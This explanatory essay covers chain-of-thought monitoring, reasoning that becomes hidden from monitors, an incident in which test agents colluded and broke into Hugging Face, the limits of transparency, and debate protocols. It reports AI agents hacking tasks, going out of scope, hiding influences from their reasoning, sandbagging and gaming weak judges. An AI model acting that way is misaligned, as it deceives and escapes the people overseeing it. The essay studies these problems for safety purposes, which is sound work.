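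This argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand the words, because a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because the models learned to use language from human writing.

The usual way of training reasoning models also helps, because developers reward the model for a good final answer and mostly leave the chain of thought ungraded. The text can therefore contain things that training would discourage the model from telling a user. Models that were about to exploit a flaw in a task have written "Let's hack", and one model wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. A monitor, usually another language model, can read such text and flag or block what follows.

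Models also think out loud on tasks that they could do without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this habit from the need to write, and consider the habit less reliable because training could remove it. They don't know how much monitoring's success so far depends on each. They expect many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, to involve hard reasoning. But some harmful acts need very little thought. For example, an agent that can authorize payments could approve a fraudulent one with a single word.

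"Chain of Thought Monitorability" calls the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile because ordinary decisions in AI development could end it. Much more training that rewards only results might make the text drift away from readable English. If developers grade the reasoning itself, perhaps to make it shorter or less offensive, the model might write what scores well instead of what it is using to decide. Training the final answers to look good could have a similar effect, because the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answers. A new architecture might also let models reason at length without writing.

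Developers can create some of this pressure by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

### How much a monitor learns from the text

Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can tell relevant facts about a system's behaviour from its reasoning, actions and other available evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of it, which use three kinds of test:

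- In an intervention test, researchers change something about the task, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the change affected the model's answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of certain theorems. The monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, researchers can reliably measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to work this out from the model's reasoning or actions.

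OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of cheating and clears 80 per cent of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest work, so it scores 0. One that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25.

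In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. They also did better when the monitored model wrote longer chains of thought. When OpenAI gave monitors more time to reason, those that could read the chain of thought improved faster than those that saw only actions. This is encouraging for people who hope to supervise stronger models with weaker ones.

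The researchers also asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The reasoning that models wrote before replying gave the monitor more information than their replies to the user alone.

OpenAI describes a monitor's task as predicting properties of an agent's behaviour, but in these tests the model has already finished its work, so the scores measure how well the monitor explains past behaviour.

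Some influences on an answer leave little trace in the chain of thought. OpenAI found very low monitorability in a test of whether models were telling users what they wanted to hear. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. These figures may make the chain of thought look less informative than it is. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that left out a hint the model had used still counted as faithful on other measures.

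### Recurrent depth and GPT-6 Astra

The argument that long reasoning must pass through the text depends on the model going through its layers only once for each word. With recurrent depth, a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before writing a word, so less of its reasoning appears in the text. If the 60-layer model above went through its middle 20 layers five times, it could do 140 steps per word instead of 60. The 500-step problem would then need only four passes and might leave as few as three intermediate words.

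Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a rough measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without putting it into words. In the simplified example, the loops raise this from 60 steps to 140. The increase could be much larger if a model can store results from its later loops and use them in the early loops of the next word, because a long calculation could then continue from word to word without appearing in any of them. The words might be little more than filler, and limiting the loops per word wouldn't limit the whole calculation.

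Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, a method that can save computing power, in part of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. According to a second-hand account by Trade The News, OpenAI had reportedly limited Astra's use of the method to keep the chain of thought legible. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the reported use of recurrent depth "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had co-written the 2025 paper with Korbak, called the reporting "confused". He didn't deny that the company had used recurrent depth, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka questioned whether recurrent depth has anything to do with hidden reasoning.

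OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors reading only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most text lengths. Monitors given everything generally scored lower too, while monitors given only actions scored higher. OpenAI attributes part of that increase to monitors' mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol.

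Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and much but not all of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of the same length. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons it gave in its chain of thought looked independent of that opinion. In coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing the rules. OpenAI doesn't think this wording necessarily shows that Astra was hiding anything.

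Astra also has less need to write out its reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well it solved competition maths problems without a chain of thought. AISI measured the problems' difficulty in minutes. Astra solved half the problems at a difficulty of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI could generally understand the reasoning Astra did write, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases.

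OpenAI reports that Astra is better than earlier models at shaping what its visible reasoning reveals. The company's later system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the newer model improved further in some tests.

A monitor can even perform worse when it reads a model's reasoning. Exame describes a simulated security test in which AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only a log of actions, and 51 per cent when it also received the full chain of thought. OpenAI's report of the test gives neither the number of logs nor an explanation. The chain of thought may have offered a plausible justification for actions that the monitor would otherwise have flagged. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. The result conflicts with the general pattern in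 OpenAI's evaluations, so developers can't assume that giving a monitor more text will improve its judgement.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, looked for the causes of these changes. It measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model performs without a chain of thought and how much control it has over what it writes in one. Performance without a chain of thought improved with some changes to the architecture and as models became better at predicting text in the first stage of training. More reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could increase control. OpenAI accepts that neither measure is a perfect guide to monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

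So recurrent depth is only one possible cause. A company could keep the ordinary architecture and still find that its next model does reasoning steps internally that the previous model had to write down.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

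METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of the break-in on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the break-in. METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour, and concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how their test's scoring program worked. Anyone who saw only the break-in might reasonably have guessed that they wanted to steal the test's answers.

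Investigators couldn't have established this motive nearly as well from the actions alone, since an agent looking for answers and an agent studying the scoring program may break into the same server. METR published its conclusion more than six weeks after the attack. The agents' reasoning helped people explain the attack, but nobody had used it to predict the attack or stop it in time.

A monitor that could interrupt the agents might have stopped the attack by reading the plan as an agent wrote it. In *Path to Astra*, published shortly before the model's release, OpenAI wrote that tests after the incident led it to believe its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack. It has since extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, including during training and evaluations. OpenAI is now more likely to read a plan in time, although a large group of agents can produce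 far more reasoning than people can read.

The explanation also helped OpenAI make a different kind of prediction. The incident had centred on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, so OpenAI took some of the hardest and planted a forbidden shortcut near each one. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting. In a sample of its reasoning on these problems, 43 per cent of runs included speculation about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them. Astra's reasoning included such speculation in fewer than 4 per cent of cases, and Astra never attacked the shortcut.

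Someone with these figures could forecast roughly how often GPT-5.6 Sol would cheat on similar problems, but not which weakness it would exploit, or how. OpenAI also warns that Astra's clean record in this test doesn't show that it would respect every boundary elsewhere.

AISI's tests of Astra show how hard it can be to predict an action even from reasoning that discusses it directly. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to be available by accident. In a group of runs chosen because they were likely to lead Astra out of bounds, its chain of thought always considered which targets were within the scope of the task. Astra often attacked targets outside that scope anyway. An observer who stopped reading when Astra raised the question would not have known whether it would stay within scope.

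The instructions were more useful for prediction. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when they didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's choices, so these rates may differ in the real world.

### Opacity as a design decision

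When a model does badly at a task, its actions may not show whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately underperforms in AI safety research. Its mistakes could look like honest ones, but a chain of thought might reveal that it had planned them. Readable reasoning is most useful in cases like this, where people can see what a system did but not what it was trying to do. It can also explain an odd choice the system made for a good reason. In both cases, the chain of thought removes opacity if it contains the reasoning that led to the action.

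Developers partly decide how much of that reasoning the text contains. In its 2025 experiments, OpenAI found that a small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The small model needs more computing power to do this, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A company that accepts this tax may have higher costs than a competitor that doesn't. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that commercial as well as technical pressures could make it impossible to monitor AI reasoning this way.

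People outside a company can't easily tell which choice it has made. *Loss of Oversight* (AISI's Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to monitor. Redwood Research cites it for the claim that changes in architecture could greatly reduce what monitors learn from the text. Redwood Research wants companies to work with outside evaluators on verified reports of how much unwritten reasoning their models can do, including models they use only internally. The evaluators might not need to see the designs, because they could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false claims.

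Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it avoids directly teaching the model to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. On models with undamaged reasoning, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. Nobody has yet shown that the method would recover what Astra leaves unwritten. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning might learn to add an informative account of its answer, but it wouldn't need that account to reach the answer.

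## What stays uncertain when every step is visible

Suppose an AI system plans better than any person, and its developers have full transparency, meaning they can read and understand every internal step before it acts. Nobody has come close to such transparency with a real system. But if the developers in this idealised case still can't predict something, opacity can't be the reason.

Full transparency would resolve a lot of uncertainty. Once the planner decides to send an email, the reader can see it and stop it before it goes out. That may be enough for someone who is only worried that an agent might delete a database.

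### Arguments that understanding would not be enough

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts AI systems with bridges and planes. Engineers design a bridge part by part from physical principles they understand, so they can predict how it will behave in a wide range of conditions. AI developers train a system until it performs well, then run experiments to find out what it can do. Better interpretability would narrow that difference, but Carlsmith doesn't think the lack of "mechanistic understanding" is the fundamental problem. Even with that understanding, he writes, the difficulty of predicting an agent much more sophisticated than people "might well persist".

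His reasons are that such an agent may consider options no person would, and may understand physical and social processes that people don't. He hedges the claim and doesn't develop it much. He also says it is an open empirical question how much of the safety of other technologies came from understanding and how much from trial and error.

Yudkowsky is more definite in "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of obstacles to surviving advanced AI, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. Point 28 is that people can't mentally check all the possibilities a smarter system examines or foresee all its options. Point 29 is that its outputs take effect in the real world, which nobody fully knows, so people can't tell from an output whether its consequences will be good. Point 36 gives the example of someone in the thirteenth century who is shown a correct design for an air conditioner. They wouldn't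 understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they don't know.

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team rated every point on the list, and points 28 and 36 were among those they agreed with most. This support is weaker than it sounds because some of them rated one-line summaries. The summary of point 36 left out the air conditioner and said only that people can't contain a strong AI because human operators aren't secure. The team also noted that people often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger followed from it.

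A reader of a fully visible plan can fall short in at least five ways, and each has a different remedy. Yudkowsky's air conditioner can illustrate all of them with a little embroidery. Imagine that a thirteenth-century steward asks a planner that knows modern physics to keep his lord's hall cool in summer. The planner designs a sealed loop of iron pipe, half of it in the hall and half outside, with a pump that a waterwheel drives:

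1. Liquid ammonia boils in the indoor pipe and takes heat from the air of the hall.
2. The pump squeezes the vapour, which makes it hotter than the air outside.
3. The vapour loses heat through the outdoor pipe until it turns back into liquid.
4. The liquid passes through a narrow valve. Its pressure falls, it becomes very cold, and it flows back into the hall.

### Before the planner has reasoned

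When the steward sets the task in the morning, the planner hasn't yet worked out what to recommend. He may expect thick curtains, or river water running over the floor, because those are the solutions he can think of himself. He could understand everything inside the planner at that moment and still not find the words "iron pipe" in it. Full transparency doesn't remove this logical uncertainty about what the planner will recommend.

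This uncertainty matters to a company deciding whether to connect a system to its accounts, or a regulator deciding whether to allow a product on the market. Both must decide before users have set most of the tasks the system will face. They can't approve the system's plans for those tasks one at a time because the plans don't exist yet.

The obvious remedy is for the steward to let the planner finish and read the result before handing over the iron. Rehearsing the task with a copy works similarly. Either might take the steward an afternoon, but a company whose system has to respond to a cyberattack within seconds may not have time for them. The company would have to give permission in advance, based on a forecast.

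### More steps than anyone can read

The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At a minute each, one person would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read them. To keep up with the attack over its three days, a company would have needed about 49 people reading eight hours a day.

Dividing up the reading can make readers miss a plan that is clear only when someone reads two messages together. If the company deals messages out to 49 readers at random, the chance that the same reader gets both is about 1 in 49. Giving each reader whole conversations would help, as long as the plan stays within one conversation.

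The company could also read a random 1 per cent of the messages, or 700, in under twelve hours. If 300 of the 70,000 messages mention the break-in, the sample has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one message mentions it, the chance is 1 per cent. Sampling can therefore show what agents do habitually, but it will usually miss a single important message.

Full transparency would show every internal step, and messages are also only a small part of that. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that anyone could in principle convert a neural network into an enormous decision tree made of "if" statements. People could read any part of the tree, but that wouldn't make the whole understandable.

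Yampolskiy calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a network that approves mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and every weight is a copy of the network, so it is no easier to understand. Naming only the two most important facts makes the explanation easy to follow but leaves out the other ninety-eight, and a network that used only those two might have decided differently.

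He uses a result about file compression to argue that some decisions must be like this. There are 2ᴺ possible files of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every file without losing information. The result is correct, but it doesn't establish whether the decisions people care about are among those that resist shortening. Random files resist it, but a sensible mortgage decision is far from random. Most readers also don't need complete accuracy. An applicant who wants to know whether her age counted against her doesn't need all hundred weights, because the bank can change the age on the form and run the network again.

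### Steps that rest on things the reader doesn't know

The steward reads the whole plan, which is short, and still doesn't expect a cold hall. He might even expect a warmer one, since in his experience things that rub and pump get hot. Arbital distinguishes between options that people can't think of and options that they wouldn't recognise as good even if someone showed them. The steward might not have thought of putting river water on the floor, but he would understand that option immediately, whereas he would turn down the loop of pipe.

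Full transparency doesn't rule this out, because the steward can know what every step means without knowing whether it's true. One step in the planner's reasoning is that ammonia boils even on the coldest day of winter unless something squeezes it. The steward can understand that sentence without having any reason to believe it or seeing that it's relevant to cooling a hall.

A missing concept is harder to supply than a missing fact. To follow the whole loop, the steward has to think of heat as something that moves between bodies and of pressure as something that changes a liquid's boiling point. Each idea depends on others he hasn't met. Yampolskiy calls a decision incomprehensible if no person could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it. Full transparency supplies an accurate account of every decision, the record itself, so it no longer matters if the planner is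 bad at explaining itself. But transparency doesn't settle whether anyone can understand that record.

The steward may be as clever as any modern engineer, but he lacks physics that schoolchildren now learn. Yudkowsky's air conditioner example therefore shows only that a gap in knowledge is enough to make a visible plan baffling. To apply the example to AI, Yudkowsky also needs the claim that a smarter system will discover things people don't know, which he makes in point 30.

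People disagree about how soon that will happen. In point 33, Yudkowsky calls the thinking of such systems "utterly alien". Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this is very unclear. He thinks AI systems may learn much of how to think by predicting people, and may build up most of their scientific knowledge in a way human scientists would recognise. He also expects AI systems to transform the world, because they are fast and cheap, well before they understand much of it better than people do. The DeepMind researchers were divided on point 33, and one disagreed because of the "natural abstraction hypothesis", roughly the idea that different minds studying the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts.

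If Christiano is right, readers will struggle with the number of steps long before they meet one they can't understand. Current evidence somewhat favours him, since reasoning models still write mostly in ordinary language. But he accepts that training may find opaque models of the world far more efficiently than anything like human science could. AI systems would then know things that people don't, even if the systems were trying to help people understand.

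Teaching reduces this kind of uncertainty. The study of grandmasters who learned some of AlphaZero's ideas suggests that teaching can work to some extent on experts. But it takes time and works best when someone already knows which idea the learner is missing.

### What the plan does to the world

Full transparency would show how an AI system makes a plan, but not how the physical environment or other people will respond to it. A plan can have effects the system never considered, and those would not appear in the record of its planning.

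Twentieth-century engineers completely understood how their air conditioners worked. From the 1930s, manufacturers filled many of the machines with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed ideal because they neither burned nor poisoned anyone. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. A perfect record of the engineers' reasoning wouldn't have revealed the danger, because none of them had thought of it.

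People can approve a plan without knowing all its effects if they are confident that certain bad effects won't happen, and they can often get that confidence. They approve new bakeries this way, though nobody could list everything a bakery will lead to. Yudkowsky's point 30 is about full understanding. He argues that if people can understand all the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain. His point 29 is stronger when the bad effects are slow or hard to trace. One of the DeepMind researchers who agreed with point 29 thought that this was the normal situation in important domains. Christiano also accepts that many harmful actions would have no consequences that people could recognise for years.

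Another of the eight suggested judging the AI's reasoning when people can't judge the consequences directly. Full transparency would allow this, and readers could catch a planner that expected someone to get hurt and went ahead anyway. For harms the planner hasn't foreseen, people need small trials, measurements and plans they can reverse. The steward could cool a storeroom for one summer before anyone sleeps beside the pipes. A trial like that would soon reveal a leak, but it wouldn't have revealed the damage to the ozone layer.

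### Inputs that haven't arrived

If the finished air conditioner has a device that stops the pump when the hall is cool enough, the steward can predict what the machine will do on any day of the year. He can't predict the planner this way, because the river may dry up or a visiting bishop may condemn the pipes as sorcery, and the planner would then have to think again. The record of its first plan contains that new reasoning only if the planner considered those events in advance.

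AI developers face this problem whenever they move a system from testing to real use. Carlsmith notes that good behaviour is easier to ensure when real conditions resemble those in which people have already checked the system, but he doubts that developers can make the two closely alike. The world changes, and the system's own actions change it further. A system also has more influence in real use than in a test, and a sophisticated one might notice the difference.

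Yudkowsky adds that some problems may first appear only in dangerous conditions. A system can't seriously weigh an opportunity to escape its operators' control until it has one. Most of the DeepMind team accepted this, though two commented that researchers can safely create and study similar situations beforehand. Christiano rejects the idea of a single drastic jump from safe to dangerous conditions. He expects developers to keep training their systems as their abilities gradually increase, which would make each new set of conditions less surprising. Even with this gradual training, there would still be inputs that nobody had tried.

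Reading the record again after every new input would remove most of this uncertainty. The steward could tell the planner not to act on its new plan for the bishop until the steward has read it. A planner that has to wait can act only as fast as its reader can read, so this method suits a hall better than a stock exchange. The alternative is to limit the inputs, for example by letting the system receive messages only from certain people.

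### What the planner can't predict either

Some of the steward's uncertainty would remain even if he were as clever as the planner, because the planner can't know next summer's weather either. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* uses weather to show how a lack of data limits any long-range forecast, however good the reasoning. Something similar may be true of human societies. Sotala adds that people aren't necessarily near those limits, so a better mind might still forecast much better than they do.

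Only what remains after subtracting chance, chaos and missing data is due to superior cognition, counting the planner's extra knowledge as part of it. In the steward's case, the division looks roughly like this:

| What the steward can't predict | What the planner can't predict either | What only the steward lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The design, before planning starts | Which design it will settle on | The ability to work one out by evening |
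| What is in a very long record | Almost nothing, once it has finished | Time to read it |
| Whether the hall will get cold | Whether the pipe has a hidden crack | The physics of boiling and pressure |
| Effects outside the hall | Next summer's weather | The fact that the outdoor pipe will heat the courtyard |
| The planner's response to a surprise | Which surprise will come | What the planner will conclude from it |

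In the first row, the planner can't predict its final choice any better than the steward can before it starts, but it can work out the answer by thinking for an hour, and he can't.

Full transparency would help a reader make this division, because the record would include the planner's probabilities. Suppose the steward puts the chance of a cold hall at 5 per cent and finds that the planner's estimate is 90 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent reflects a possible crack in the pipe that nobody can see. Unless somebody inspects the pipe, no amount of physics would justify the steward in being more than 90 per cent sure. The 85-point gap between the two estimates comes from the planner's information and calculations. The steward could adopt the planner's figure without understanding it if its earlier estimates had proved reliable. If about ninety of a hundred earlier predictions made at 90 per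 cent had come true, he would have good reason to trust the planner on similar questions.

### How far readers can manage without grasping the whole plan

Each step of a plan may be simple even if the whole plan is not. Yampolskiy gives the example of a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has only one legal reply each time, the proof is a single line of play that a beginner can follow. If the opponent has three replies each time, the proof has 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines. Each line is just as easy to follow, but checking them all at one minute each would take about 2,950 hours.

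So simple steps are enough when there are few of them, or when the reader is looking for something that would show up in a single step, such as a payment, but not when the danger lies in a combination. The steward might approve an iron pipe, a jar of ammonia to be kept in the courtyard and a tightly closed hall, each harmless on its own. But ammonia is poisonous, and if the pipe leaks it into the hall while people are asleep there, it could kill them.

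Readers can also ask for explanations. When the steward asks why the hall should get cold, the planner tells him to put a drop of strong spirit on his hand. His skin feels cold as the spirit dries, because a liquid takes in heat when it turns to vapour. This explains only part of the loop, but he can test it in a minute without having to trust the planner. Explanations are most valuable when they lead to a test like this. They are less useful when the reader would need years of study first, or when the planner simplifies, which Yampolskiy compares to telling a small child that a stork brings babies. He also worries that a system could choose whatever explanation its listener would find most convincing. With full transparency, the listener could catch this if they found the right place in the record. A cautious steward could reject every plan he doesn't understand, but then he would never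 have a cool hall.

Only a few steps may matter for safety. If a system can do serious harm only by spending money or sending data offsite, people can watch for those steps and ignore the rest. But they have to know which steps are dangerous, or they could spend their time checking harmless ones and miss those that matter.

Full transparency would help him here, because the planner knows that ammonia is poisonous. He could search the record for every step in which the planner considered injury or death, without knowing any chemistry. But the search would work only for dangers the planner had thought about. A search for "ozone" in the records of the engineers who chose chlorofluorocarbons would have found nothing, because they hadn't considered the effect on ozone.

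## Checking a plan you could not have found

People can often confirm that something works even though they couldn't have found it themselves. Someone who could never have designed an air conditioner can still tell whether it cools a room. If people can check an AI system's plan before anyone acts on it, they may not need to predict the plan. How much this helps depends on how much easier the plan is to check than to find, which varies enormously from task to task.

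The simplest way to factor 8,051 by hand is to try the prime numbers in turn. The first 22 fail, and the 23rd, 83, divides it exactly to give 97. Someone given "83 × 97" needs only one multiplication to confirm it. With larger numbers, the gap becomes huge. An ordinary computer can multiply two random 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for it to factor the product.

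The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate, which is extra information that lets someone confirm an answer with far less work than it took to find. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Many planning problems are in NP. Finding out whether a van can visit 40 addresses in under 100 miles may take a very long search, but anyone can add up the distances along a proposed route. Most experts believe that answering some NP questions is much harder than checking their certificates, though nobody has proved it.

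A certificate confirms only the answer to the question someone asked. The 98-mile route shows that the van can make the trip in under 100 miles. It doesn't show whether a 90-mile route exists or whether the van might get stuck under a low bridge.

### Plans that have to answer an opponent

A plan for winning a game is harder to certify because it needs an answer to everything the opponent might do. With 30 possible replies at each of five turns, the plan has to cover 30⁵, or 24.3 million, lines of play. A computer could check that many, but with ten turns there would be about 590 trillion. Some chess endings can be won by a short method, but nobody knows a general way to write a short certificate that a strategy wins.

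*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and uses the board game Go as an example. A novice can't tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but a second copy of AlphaZero can play against the first to the end of the game, when the novice only has to count the score. If both sides play perfectly, one game is enough to show who was winning at the start. The judge sees only one sequence of moves and relies on the players to have picked the one that matters.

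The method also works on questions that aren't games. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168:

1. The judge asks her how many are below 500 and how many are above. If she gives the true figure of 95 for the lower half, she has to claim 75 for the upper half, where there are only 73.
2. Bob, her opponent, points to the half with the false figure.
3. Alice splits that half in two, and Bob again points to a false figure.
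4. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

The judge only adds up pairs of figures and tests one number.

In symbols, an NP question *q* has the form ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*), which means there is some certificate *x* that the judge H accepts. If an opponent can reply once, the form becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*), so H must accept *x* whatever the reply *y*. Longer debates continue to alternate between ∃ and ∀. Irving and colleagues prove that debates with a polynomial number of turns can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in games with a limited number of turns.

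The theorem in "AI safety via debate" assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is a polynomial-time program suited to the problem. The paper offers this only as an analogy for people judging real AI systems. The case for debate with human judges rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can test.

Debate could also reduce how much the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation in which Alice writes down the result of every step and Bob points to one he says is wrong. For a calculation of about a million simple steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits (yes-or-no symbols), of which 20 give the step's location and three give Alice's result there and its two inputs. This would greatly help someone with 70,000 messages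 to read, but the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the mistake.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Real debaters can't always find the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the obfuscated arguments problem, which came up in their debates between people. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Bob can tell that she is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which. Neither can do that, so Alice may win under the rules of the earlier debate.

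Another option is to require Alice to write out her whole argument in a form that people can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be far too long to produce, even when an AI system could check a short version.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability instead of finding the false one. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low.

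Suppose Alice makes five claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 20 per cent chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by 20 percentage points. If she breaks that claim into five more and hides the flaw again, he is off by about 4 points. Alice scores higher when his errors are larger, so she gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find.

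The protocol comes with two guarantees. Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does, provided each step has only a few claims. An honest Alice can win if she can answer every smaller question herself and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless, most of the rest still find that it works. An argument with a hundred steps that must all be right is not stable. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is. Alice can therefore lose with a correct argument if it is unstable. A human judge still has to answer the final small question, and the proof assumes that the judge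 gets it right.

An earlier preprint of this paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error.

### Weaker judges in experiments

People have more trouble with the final question than the theorems assume. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known topics in science and technology. In the main test, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, so people still chose the wrong statement about four times in ten after the debate. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised accuracy more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued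 for one answer instead, accuracy did not change meaningfully (51 per cent before, 49 per cent after).

The results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for such differences. They gave AI judges a stronger model's answers to 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles, sometimes with a critic's arguments. The critic helped in three of five pairings of stronger model and judge, reducing the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's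 claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a judge gains little from a critic that is no better at assessing the answers.

Judging is harder during training, because the stronger model can learn which errors the judge misses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent when it trained with an answer key. But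 in early runs the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured its long responses. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer, which can also cut off a good objection.

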